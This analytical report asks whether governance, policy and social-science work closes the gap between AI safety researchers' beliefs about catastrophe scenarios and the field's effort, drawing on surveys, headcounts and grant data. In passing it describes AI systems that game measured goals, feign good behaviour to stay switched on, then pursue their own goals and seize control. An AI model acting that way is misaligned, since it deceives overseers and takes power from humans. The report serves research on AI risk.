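# Does governance, policy and social-science work close the gap between AI safety researchers' beliefs and their effort?

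## What researchers believe, and why their effort seems not to match

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of the field worries about the worst case, an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This could happen in several ways. An AI system could pursue its own goals and seize control. Governments could fight a war that AI had made more likely or more deadly, or a small group could use AI to take power permanently. People could also gradually lose their say over the economy and the state without anyone having planned it.

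Researchers in the field spread their probabilities widely across these routes, but the people who probe and test AI systems for safety work mostly on the first route, AI systems that seize control. This may be a real mismatch between what researchers believe and what they do, or it may disappear once one also counts the lawyers, economists and policy researchers who work on chip exports, treaties and checks on government power.

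In this report, a scenario is a description of how AI could lead to an existential catastrophe; many researchers call it a threat model. In a structural scenario, the harm comes from competition, incentives or institutions, and no single system or person intends it. Technical work is research on AI systems themselves, such as alignment (getting systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), evaluations and monitoring. Governance work is research, policy design and advocacy on the rules, institutions and agreements that shape how AI is built and used.

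The effort gap for a scenario is the difference between the probability researchers give it and the share of the field's people and money that goes to it. Suppose researchers give a scenario a 20% probability and 5% of the field's effort goes to it. The gap is then 15 percentage points. The figure depends on whose probability one uses and what one counts as effort, and most of the disagreement starts with those two choices.

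Four kinds of non-technical work could fill the gap.

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which a government can count, license or refuse to export. A government can do much less about a published algorithm.

International coordination is the attempt to get rival states, and the companies in them, to accept common limits on AI, or at least to warn each other when something goes wrong. Much of the work is on verification, because a government is unlikely to slow down because of a promise it cannot check.

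Institutional design means working out rules, rights and bodies that keep power accountable when AI does much of the work. Today, soldiers and civil servants can refuse an order, and rulers have to take that into account. People in this area ask what could replace such refusals if software did those jobs.

The economics of human disempowerment deals with wages, taxes and political bargaining power in a world where firms and states no longer need much human labour. Its main concern is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) credits the idea to Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who expect the danger to come from interactions between several social systems as humans gradually lose control of each.

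### The 2020 scenario survey

The best evidence on how safety researchers divide their probability among AI existential risk scenarios is six years old. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports answers from 75 of the 135 researchers approached in August 2020, a response rate of 56%. The recipients were independent researchers or worked at safety and governance organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and the funder Open Philanthropy.

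The respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened, and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had brought it about:

- "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book of that name. A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future then contains very little of what people value.
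- Part 2 of "What failure looks like", an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- Part 1 of the same essay. AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the goals people actually care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
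- War. Humans fight each other with nuclear, AI-enabled or other weapons, in a conflict that would not have ended in catastrophe without developments in AI.
- Misuse. One or more actors deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside a war of the kind just described.
- Other scenarios, a catch-all.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post on the survey, illustrates both parts of Christiano's essay. Its example for part 1 is a robot policeman that is ordered to lower the crime rate and finds it easiest to make crimes hard to report. If the same thing happened across a whole society, every indicator would look fine while the things they were meant to measure collapsed. For part 2, it describes AI systems that behave well because good behaviour keeps them switched on and in charge of resources. If some shock then weakens human control, many of them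 may turn to their real goals at once.

Respondents, taken together, did not rate any of the five named scenarios as much more likely than the others. The median probabilities for the five ranged from 10% to 12.5%, and the means from 15% to 18%. "Other" had a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. Some respondents described what they had in mind under "other", and Clarke and colleagues noted that most of those scenarios had no public write-up.

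The similar medians reflect a mix of individual uncertainty and disagreement between respondents. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of answers ran from 5% to 20%, and answers differed from the mean by 13 percentage points on average. That difference would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6.

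Disagreement this wide doesn't by itself justify a mismatch between beliefs and effort, because if each researcher worked on the scenario they thought most likely, the field's effort would still be spread over many scenarios.

Clarke and colleagues treated "Superintelligence" and both parts of "What failure looks like" as variants of one concern, misaligned AI systems that take control of the future. The median respondent put 50% on the three together. This exceeds the sum of the three medians because it is the median of each person's own total. Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. They may have come to doubt the scenario, or just to expect something else to happen first.

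### How much weight the survey can bear

The figures are conditional probabilities, so they show how respondents divided the risk of an AI catastrophe but not how large they thought it was. Shares are the right measure for comparing beliefs with effort, but the average gives every respondent equal weight, however likely they think a catastrophe is. According to Astral Codex Ten, which had the unpublished full results, respondents' estimates of the overall chance of an AI catastrophe ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%. Weighting each respondent's shares by their estimate of the overall risk could change the averages considerably, but nobody outside the survey team can calculate this without the individual answers.

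The scenarios also overlap. A war might break out because influence-seeking AI systems provoked it, and a dictator might lose control of the AI that put him in power. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also defined a catastrophe "due to AI" broadly, as any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if an aligned AI would have prevented it. The survey team replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have told the respondents so. At least one respondent remembered being unsure about this.

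Who answered the survey matters more for this question, because the sample included governance researchers. Comparing its 50% with the work of technical researchers alone sets a mixed group's beliefs against the effort of only part of that group, which may explain some of the apparent gap.

The survey is also old. It dates from August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Clarke and colleagues noted that almost all the scenarios other than "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the four years before they published. Opinions shifted that much in four years, so they have presumably shifted again in the six years since the survey.

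Finally, part 1 of "What failure looks like" is hard to classify. It belongs to the misalignment family because its AI systems pursue the wrong goals, but no system stages a takeover. Humans slowly lose influence because firms and agencies keep adopting systems that score well on the measures they are judged by. That makes the scenario at least partly structural, and fairly close to gradual disempowerment.

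The size of the gap depends on whether part 1 is classed as misalignment or as structural risk. Suppose 90% of technical work deals with misaligned systems. If all three scenarios count as misalignment, they account for 50% of the probability, and the share of effort exceeds that by 40 points. If part 1 counts as structural instead, and makes up an assumed 15 of those 50 points, the excess grows to 55 points even though the work is the same. The excess shrinks again if some of the technical work also addresses part 1, as research on teaching AI systems hard-to-measure goals plausibly does. A single figure for the gap therefore means little unless it comes with an explanation of how part 1 was classified.

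### Do technical and governance researchers believe different things?

One possible explanation is that people sort themselves by concern. Those who fear misaligned AI may go into technical work, and those who fear war and misuse may go into governance, so that each group's effort matches its own beliefs.

Governance, policy and social-science work closes only a little of the gap. Astral Codex Ten reported a slight tendency for people in government and policy to worry more about war and misuse, and for technical people to worry more about misalignment. The blog estimated from graphs that the difference was something like 10% versus 15%. A five-point difference can't explain why a technical researcher who assigns a substantial share of the risk to war and misuse spends the whole week on alignment.

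In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and 44 answered. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical safety research, and how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer to the first question was 20% and the mean about 30%. For the second, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

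His survey has little data on differences between the disciplines. At the five research organisations, 11 of 19 technical and strategy researchers gave more than 10% to the first question. That included 10 of the 15 technical researchers, which leaves one of the four strategy researchers. The difference is in the expected direction, but four people are too few to draw a conclusion from. The differences between organisations were much larger. On the second question, the median was 70% at MIRI and 26% at OpenAI. Where people worked seems to have predicted their beliefs better than whether they did technical or strategy work, though MIRI had few respondents and all of them knew that a colleague had written the questions.

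The answers to Bensinger's two questions should be about equal if more technical research could remove all the risk from misaligned systems. Several respondents explained why theirs were not. One feared that a developer would apply a good solution badly or not at all, and that anyone who gave up performance for safety would lose out to competitors. Another, who answered 20% and 90%, called technical research necessary but not sufficient. These respondents believed in the misalignment scenarios but doubted that technical work was enough to prevent them, so even the half of the probability assigned to misalignment in 2020 is not a case for technical work alone.

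### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 question since. The newer surveys ask different things of different people.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their familiarity with basic AI safety ideas. Their opinions fell into two clusters. People in one see AI as a controllable tool, think talk of catastrophe is overblown and trust that someone can always switch off a misbehaving system. People in the other see future AI as an agent that may be impossible to control, and expect it to develop drives such as self-preservation. Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means,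 such as power and self-preservation.

For understanding the effort gap, the survey is mainly useful as a warning against treating "AI experts" in general as a stand-in for safety researchers. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers gave the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Field's sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them recruited through a single fellowship in Cambridge, and about one in ten of the people he emailed replied. He did not ask respondents to divide a probability among scenarios.

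*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), is closer in spirit to the 2020 survey. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. For each risk, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation.

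| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, no further measures | The same, with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Here too, misalignment, the main focus of technical safety work, ranks close to power centralisation and racing between developers. The margins of error are wide (12% to 25% for power centralisation), so the order means little. When the experts each picked the three risks that most concerned them, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. One participant wrote that the self-reinforcing dynamics of power centralisation were "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone."

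This study should not be read as an update of the 2020 figures. A loss of 100 billion dollars is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, five years is a short horizon for a slow loss of human influence, and Saeri and colleagues drew on a much broader group than the safety field. Their category of dangerous capabilities covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents, so it cannot be assigned to either side of the comparison. The study does show that an even spread of concern is not unique to one small community in 2020.

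Forecasters have begun to study related questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 that includes questions on authoritarianism and on the chance that a major government restricts the release of a model. Many of the forecasts are conditional on particular scenarios of AI progress, to isolate the extra risk from fast progress. This helps in judging how large a risk is, but it doesn't divide one catastrophe among its possible causes.

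### The gap when only technical work counts

The argument for a gap is roughly that safety researchers put about half of their probability, or less on a stricter reading of part 1, on misaligned systems taking control, and the rest on war, misuse and scenarios that hardly anyone has written down. Yet technical safety work is aimed overwhelmingly at misaligned systems taking control. Clarke and colleagues also observed that the "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than other scenarios to which researchers gave about the same probability.

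Solving alignment would not solve the rest of the problem, and might make it worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma. A misaligned artificial general intelligence may disempower humanity, and the usual response, in the literature and at the leading AI companies, is to work on alignment. But an aligned one does what some group of humans wants, which gives that group a degree of power that plausibly no human can be trusted with. On this argument, technical work reduces the first danger but leaves the second for others to address.

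Some leading figures in the field appear to share the complaint. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees where the community should put more or fewer resources. Of the 59 whose answers became public, 43 wanted more for scenarios in which humans use AI to seize power. Respondents leaned very slightly towards fewer resources for misaligned AI takeover, though those who expected advanced AI soonest leaned towards more. Only 15% named technical safety research among the areas most in need of significantly more resources. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and had put memos favouring this shift on the reading list. The organisers replied that the memos had less influence than he claimed. The question was about additional resources, and someone can want those to go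 elsewhere without thinking that earlier resources were misspent.

Some people who work on neglected scenarios don't think takeover gets too much attention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mostly sets takeover aside because others already discuss it well, but still calls it much more neglected than it should be. If the whole field is small, a scenario can get more than its share of the field's effort and still get too little in absolute terms.

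Probabilities also don't translate into effort as directly as the argument suggests. In the comments on the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), a reader assigned each scenario to a field that could make it less likely, and calculated that improving cooperation was about half as important as hard alignment research. One of the survey's authors thought the inference unsound because the respondents were very unsure, the scenarios overlapped, and fields don't correspond to scenarios one to one. Better cooperation, for instance, would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. The reader answered that uncertain estimates are still the best ones available, and that misalignment doesn't overlap much with war and misuse. Both have a point. Comparing beliefs with effort requires knowing what share of each discipline's effort bears on each scenario, and the survey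 doesn't provide this.

People disagree about what such a table would show. Some think governance work already covers most of what technical work leaves out, so counting it would nearly close the gap. Others think governance researchers mostly worry about the same scenarios as their technical colleagues, in which case counting them would add effort without spreading it any wider. A third group looks outside the field, to arms-control specialists, political scientists and labour economists who may already be doing the missing work without calling it AI safety. A fourth group rejects the comparison, arguing that effort should go where one more person or dollar reduces the risk most, which need not be where the probability is highest.

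## The view that governance work closes most of the gap

The simplest argument that governance work closes most of the gap is based on headcount. By the best available count, nearly half of the people working on AI safety do something other than technical research. Researchers attribute about half of the risk to scenarios other than misaligned AI taking control. If the non-technical staff work on those scenarios, effort roughly matches belief.

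### McAleese's count

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that there were about 600 full-time equivalents (FTE) in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical AI safety, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. By these estimates, the technical side doubled in three years, the non-technical side grew fivefold, and the non-technical share of the field rose from 25% to 45%.

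He searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He also had data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and what the staff had produced, then chose a number he called an "intuitive guess". Non-technical organisations were harder because often only some of their staff work on AI safety, so he had to guess that fraction too.

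These are the largest entries on each side:

| Technical | FTE | Non-technical | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | European AI Office | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 | Centre for the Governance of AI | 40 |
| METR | 31 | UK AI Security Institute | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 |
| Apart Research | 30 | Epoch AI, PauseAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 20 each |

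The non-technical list includes several kinds of organization. The European AI Office is a regulator inside the European Commission, the Leverhulme Centre is a university institute in Cambridge, and PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. By McAleese's own labels, the entries in the table add up to 223 FTE in governance, 161 in research and 79 in advocacy. The remaining 26 do forecasting, support whistleblowers or monitor AI companies. The research group includes 15 FTE at Open Philanthropy, a funder whose staff also make grants for technical work.

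The fivefold growth is less certain than the current total. McAleese's 2025 list is longer than his 2022 list, and some of the organisations he added already existed in 2022. The organisations in his new tables that were active in 2022 account for 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTE, a non-technical share of 43%. If they had all been their present size in 2022, as his growth charts assume, the share would hardly have changed in three years. They were presumably smaller, so the true 2022 share was probably between 25% and 43%. One reader of the same charts concluded that governance was growing more slowly than technical safety. None of this weakens the view much, because it depends only on the current share.

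### From a headcount to a match

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Safety researchers put about half of their probability on scenarios other than misaligned AI taking control.
2. Nearly half of the people in the field do non-technical work.
3. Technical researchers work mostly on misaligned AI taking control.
4. Non-technical people work mostly on the other scenarios.

So about half of the effort goes to about half of the risk, and the gap comes from looking only at technical researchers. McAleese does not draw this conclusion, because he set out to measure growth.

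The premise that non-technical people work on the other scenarios carries nearly all the weight. Take the earlier example, in which an assumed 90% of technical work deals with misaligned takeover and the gap is 40 points as long as only technical researchers count. Now add the non-technical 45% of the field, and assume that they spend all their time on other scenarios. The share of effort outside takeover becomes

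0.55 × 10% + 0.45 × 100% = 50.5%,

and the gap is gone. If they spend only half their time on other scenarios, the share is 28% and a gap of 22 points remains. And if they divide their time exactly as their technical colleagues do, with a tenth of it outside takeover, the share is 10% and the gap is 40 points again, as if nobody had counted them.

McAleese's headcount doesn't show which catastrophe each organisation hopes to prevent, because he sorted organisations by the kind of work they do. A reader asked him whether the count covered only misalignment risks or also misuse and gradual disempowerment. He answered only for technical work, saying he thought much of the empirical work, on things like jailbreaks and robustness, bears on both misalignment and misuse. That supports the view a little, since it means technical work isn't purely about takeover, but it doesn't show which risks the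 other 500 people work on.

Some entries in his tables give supporters of the view reason for doubt, because the split between technical and non-technical work doesn't match the split between work on takeover and work on other risks. MIRI is listed on the non-technical side as an advocacy group, but it advocates a halt because it expects misaligned systems to kill everyone. The technical table includes Formation Research, with two FTE, which studies the risk that some set of values or rulers becomes permanently locked in.

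Comparing only the totals for the two halves can also hide gaps in individual scenarios. If all 500 non-technical people worked on misuse, the totals would balance even though none of them worked on war.

The size of the gap also depends on how part 1 of "What failure looks like" is classified. If its assumed 15 points move to the structural side, 65% of the probability lies outside takeover. A gap of about 15 points would then remain even if non-technical people ignored takeover entirely.

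### How firm is the 45%?

One edition of the count lists 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTE. Another gives 49 organisations and 500 FTE in the text, but its table still adds up to 45 and 489, so four organisations with 11 FTE between them are unnamed. On the technical side, the total for active organisations fell from 620 to 604 FTE after a reader noticed that Apart Research was listed twice. These errors hardly matter, because the non-technical share is 44% or 45% whichever edition one uses.

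Organisations counted on both the technical and non-technical sides affect the non-technical share a little more. McAleese divided the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and advises on policy, into 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTE. He gave Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, 5 technical and 20 non-technical. This isn't necessarily double counting, since both employ people of both kinds, but the division is a guess. Epoch's staff, for example, spend much of their time on data about chips and benchmarks, which could count as either. Counting both organisations as entirely technical lowers the non-technical share to 41%, and counting both as entirely non-technical raises it to about 50%.

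Some of the non-technical entries are probably too high. A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre pointed out that its 25 FTE cover a broad range of AI ethics, governance and humanities research, and that perhaps a quarter of this concerns the risks from transformative AI. He expected the same of other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, and McAleese accepted that he may have overestimated in some cases. Counting only a quarter of the FTE at the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute in New York lowers the non-technical total by about 40 and the share by about two percentage points.

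The printed table omits other non-technical groups. It has no entry for RAND, an American policy institute with a sizeable programme on AI and security, or for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on compute governance and international agreements. It also leaves out Anthropic's policy staff, although it lists 10 FTE for governance at each of OpenAI and DeepMind. The view depends on people like these, so a fuller list would strengthen it. Adding an assumed 100 FTE for them would raise the non-technical share to 50%.

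The largest likely error in McAleese's estimates is an undercount of technical researchers, which would weaken the view. He estimated that Anthropic had 40 FTE technical safety researchers and Google DeepMind had 30. One commenter was surprised that these numbers were so low, and another thought that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had tried to include teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, but agreed that he could be underestimating both companies, which had grown quickly. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said that his group had about 18 technical FTE, not the 10 in the table, and that many academics work on safety without calling it that or belonging to a safety organisation.

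Another commenter pointed out that McAleese's 2022 data showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the new data showed more than 100 for the same year. If every update finds people who had been there for years, the current figure is probably too low as well, and the commenter estimated that the true number is 50% to 100% higher. McAleese replied that part of the change came from a simpler growth model, which assumes that an organisation has been its present size since it opened. That explains some of the revision but doesn't rule out an undercount. If there were 900 to 1,200 technical researchers and still 500 non-technical people, the non-technical share would be between 29% and 36%.

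80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, puts the number of people doing research on AI alignment and control in that range, at around 1,000. But its footnote for that figure cites McAleese, whose total of 1,100 covers the whole field, including the 500 non-technical people. Adding 500 to the guide's 1,000, which makes the non-technical share one third, therefore counts those people twice. The calculation can still show what would follow if the technical side had about 1,000 people, which the comments on the laboratories make plausible, but it is not independent evidence for that number.

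The next table varies both the headcount and the premise about what non-technical people work on, since both are uncertain. Each cell gives the gap, in percentage points, that remains if, as before, 10% of technical work and 50% of the probability lie outside misaligned takeover.

| Non-technical share of the field | All non-technical work is on other scenarios | Half of it is | A fifth of it is |
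|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 22 | 36 |
| 33% | 10 | 27 | 37 |
| 25% | 18 | 30 | 38 |

The worst headcount in the first column reopens less than half of the original 40-point gap. The most favourable headcount, in the top row, closes only 4 or 5 points if non-technical people spend a fifth of their time on other scenarios. A rough survey of how the field's non-technical members spend their working time would therefore settle more than a better census of the field.

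There doesn't seem to be a newer census. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) thinks McAleese's figure of 1,100 is probably an undercount because he included only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. She estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Her reason fits his technical table better than his non-technical one, which already includes broad institutes such as Ada Lovelace and AI Now.

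Qureshi doesn't divide her estimate by discipline, so it doesn't support either side. If "a few thousand" means 3,000 people, a figure assumed here for illustration, the non-technical share could be anywhere from 17%, if everyone McAleese missed is technical, to 80%, if everyone he missed is non-technical.

His count is also a year old, and the field is changing quickly. By one unpublished tally, AI safety research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as he counted in the whole field. Most of them won't find a permanent job in the field straight away, but their mix of disciplines could still change the share considerably.

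### Where the money goes

Grants might provide a check on the headcount, since each has an exact size and a named recipient. The following totals for AI safety funding, in millions of dollars, are estimates compiled from public information in August 2026, and many are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
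| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |

The columns add up to about $540 million and $1.8 billion, with some double counting because funders also give through one another. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, provided nearly three quarters of the first total and accounts for more than half of the second. The forecasts are less reliable than the 2025 figures. Longview's forecast, for example, is twice what it appeared to have moved in the first half of the year. For 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* gives a total of over $50 million for catastrophic and existential risks in general, so the amount for AI may be lower than the table shows.

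In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. The organisation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. The expectation for 2026 has grown since the spring, when Coefficient Giving (2026) wrote in a hiring notice that it expected around $1 billion to cover AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together.

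Testing this view requires knowing how much of Coefficient Giving's $351 million pays for governance work, and the organisation doesn't appear to publish that figure. It describes the money as being for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which doesn't mention governance, although it funds governance work and recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington. The governance grants are either included in the total under another name or additional to it.

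According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Subtracting the $157 million from the table's $400 million leaves roughly $240 million, or 60%, for everything else.

That $240 million is a rough ceiling for governance in 2025. The true figure is probably well below it, because the money also has to pay for security and for field-building (training programmes, events and shared offices), and much of the field-building produces technical researchers. For example, MATS, which Coefficient Giving has supported since 2019, began as a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The two figures also may not cover quite the same set of grants. Governance's share of the money could therefore be about as large as the share of people McAleese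 gives it, or a small fraction of that.

The records of individual grants don't separate the two kinds of work either. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a copy of a grant record from September 2025, describes a grant of $28.7 million over three years to the research organisation FAR.AI. The money pays for a larger technical research team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team, but the record doesn't give an amount for each. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which does little or no technical research on models, received $11.5 million over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* gives that grant the same label as FAR.AI's, "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Someone could sort the 226 grants that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025 by hand, but would still have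 to guess how to divide the mixed ones.

The grants that Coefficient Giving chose to describe in 2026 lean towards technical work. The largest AI safety grant it has ever approved, $160 million, goes to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than the technical team gave in all of 2025, and about fourteen times the grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, gets more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, whose work is neither technical safety nor governance, gets $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026, mentions typical grants of between $200,000 and $2 million a year.

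The few grants highlighted in the announcement make it hard to believe that governance gets 45% of this funder's money in 2026. They are a poor sample, though, and the announcement may leave out large policy grants.

Other funders seem to lean less towards technical work, though none of them publishes a split. Longview Philanthropy lists US policy advocacy among the underfunded priorities its AI team supported in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, the programmer and investor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants liability laws, certification of data centres and legal limits on AI development. Within AI safety, Macroscopic Ventures concentrates on preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity and cybersecurity alongside model safety, so it supports technical work on scenarios other than takeover. Schmidt Sciences,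 by contrast, mostly funds academic research. Together these funders expect to give about three quarters as much as Coefficient Giving in 2026. If most of that money went to work on governance, misuse and war, it would shift the overall balance towards those areas.

Technical work costs more per person than governance work. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to ask for bigger computing budgets and for salaries that can compete for the best people, some of whom AI companies pay millions of dollars a year. Policy researchers need far less computing power. If the field had equal numbers of governance and technical researchers, governance would still receive less than half of the money. A low governance share of funding is therefore weaker evidence against the view than it seems.

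Philanthropic grant records, however carefully sorted, also leave out people whom governments pay. The European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, make up 85 of the 489 FTE in McAleese's non-technical table, about one in six. The records also leave out the safety and policy teams at AI companies, which are funded by their employers' revenue and investors.

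## The view that the gap remains because governance work targets the same scenarios

Governance researchers and technical researchers can work on preventing the same catastrophe, such as one caused by misaligned AI. A technical researcher might build a test for whether a new model deceives its developers, and a policy researcher might draft a rule requiring companies to run that test before release.

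Supporters of this view think most governance work targets the same scenarios as technical research. In safety frameworks, AI companies state which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Evaluations policy settles who runs such tests, when, and what happens after a bad result. Incident reporting rules require companies to report when a model misbehaves or a user abuses it. All of this work deals with a very capable model that escapes control or ends up in the wrong hands, which is also what technical researchers worry about. If the field's roughly 500 governance people mostly do this kind of work, they add effort without covering more scenarios.

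This governance work may still be valuable. A test may prevent nothing if no company has to run it, and several respondents to Bensinger's 2021 survey doubted that technical solutions would be enough unless they were used well. But better policy on AI takeover does little to address the fear that firms and states will stop needing people.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The complaint goes back at least to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to sorting the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, so policy concentrates there too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for offenders.

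They wanted to add a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. On a prominent but disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause and widen the war.

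Their AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find submarines and missile launchers, a state could fear losing its weapons and escalate first in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting. In situations like this, changing the behaviour of any one person or system would barely change the risk.

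Another of their examples, an accident that incentives helped to cause, shows why the structural perspective is hard to represent as a column in a table. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car was involved in a fatal crash, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

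A misaligned AI system could seize control for similar reasons if its developer had skipped some tests to stay ahead of a rival. Research on how to slow that race would address structural causes, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend, but it would still be aimed at preventing takeover. A governance researcher can therefore follow their advice without changing the effort gap, which depends on whether anyone works on the structural scenarios themselves.

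Zwetsloot and Dafoe also called for more social scientists and historians, many of whom study how outcomes such as wars and segregation can happen without anyone wanting them. With some exceptions, especially in economics, social scientists had been slow to take an interest in AI.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* later made the same complaint, that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves out a great deal. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Justin, who was then considering a career in AI governance, compared the field to the economist William Stanley Jevons. Jevons worried that Britain would run out of coal, so he never explored what would happen if it kept burning more. Justin suspects that misalignment and misuse are similar "first hurdles", which attract attention because they are the easiest dangers to imagine. The analogy is good, but it does not show how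 many people work on each risk.

### Calculating the gap with an assignment table

An assignment table gives, for each discipline, the share of its effort that bears on each scenario. With such a table and a headcount, anyone can calculate the field's effort on a scenario:

effort on a scenario = sum over disciplines of (the discipline's share of the headcount × the share of its work that bears on the scenario)

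The overall gap then combines the differences for all the scenarios:

gap = ½ × sum over scenarios of |share of belief − share of effort|

The vertical bars make surpluses and shortfalls both count as positive. Every point of surplus in one scenario is a point of shortfall in another, so the sum counts each misplaced point twice and has to be halved. The result is the share of the field's effort that would have to move for effort to match belief. It runs from 0, a perfect match, to 1, where nobody works on any scenario that researchers consider possible.

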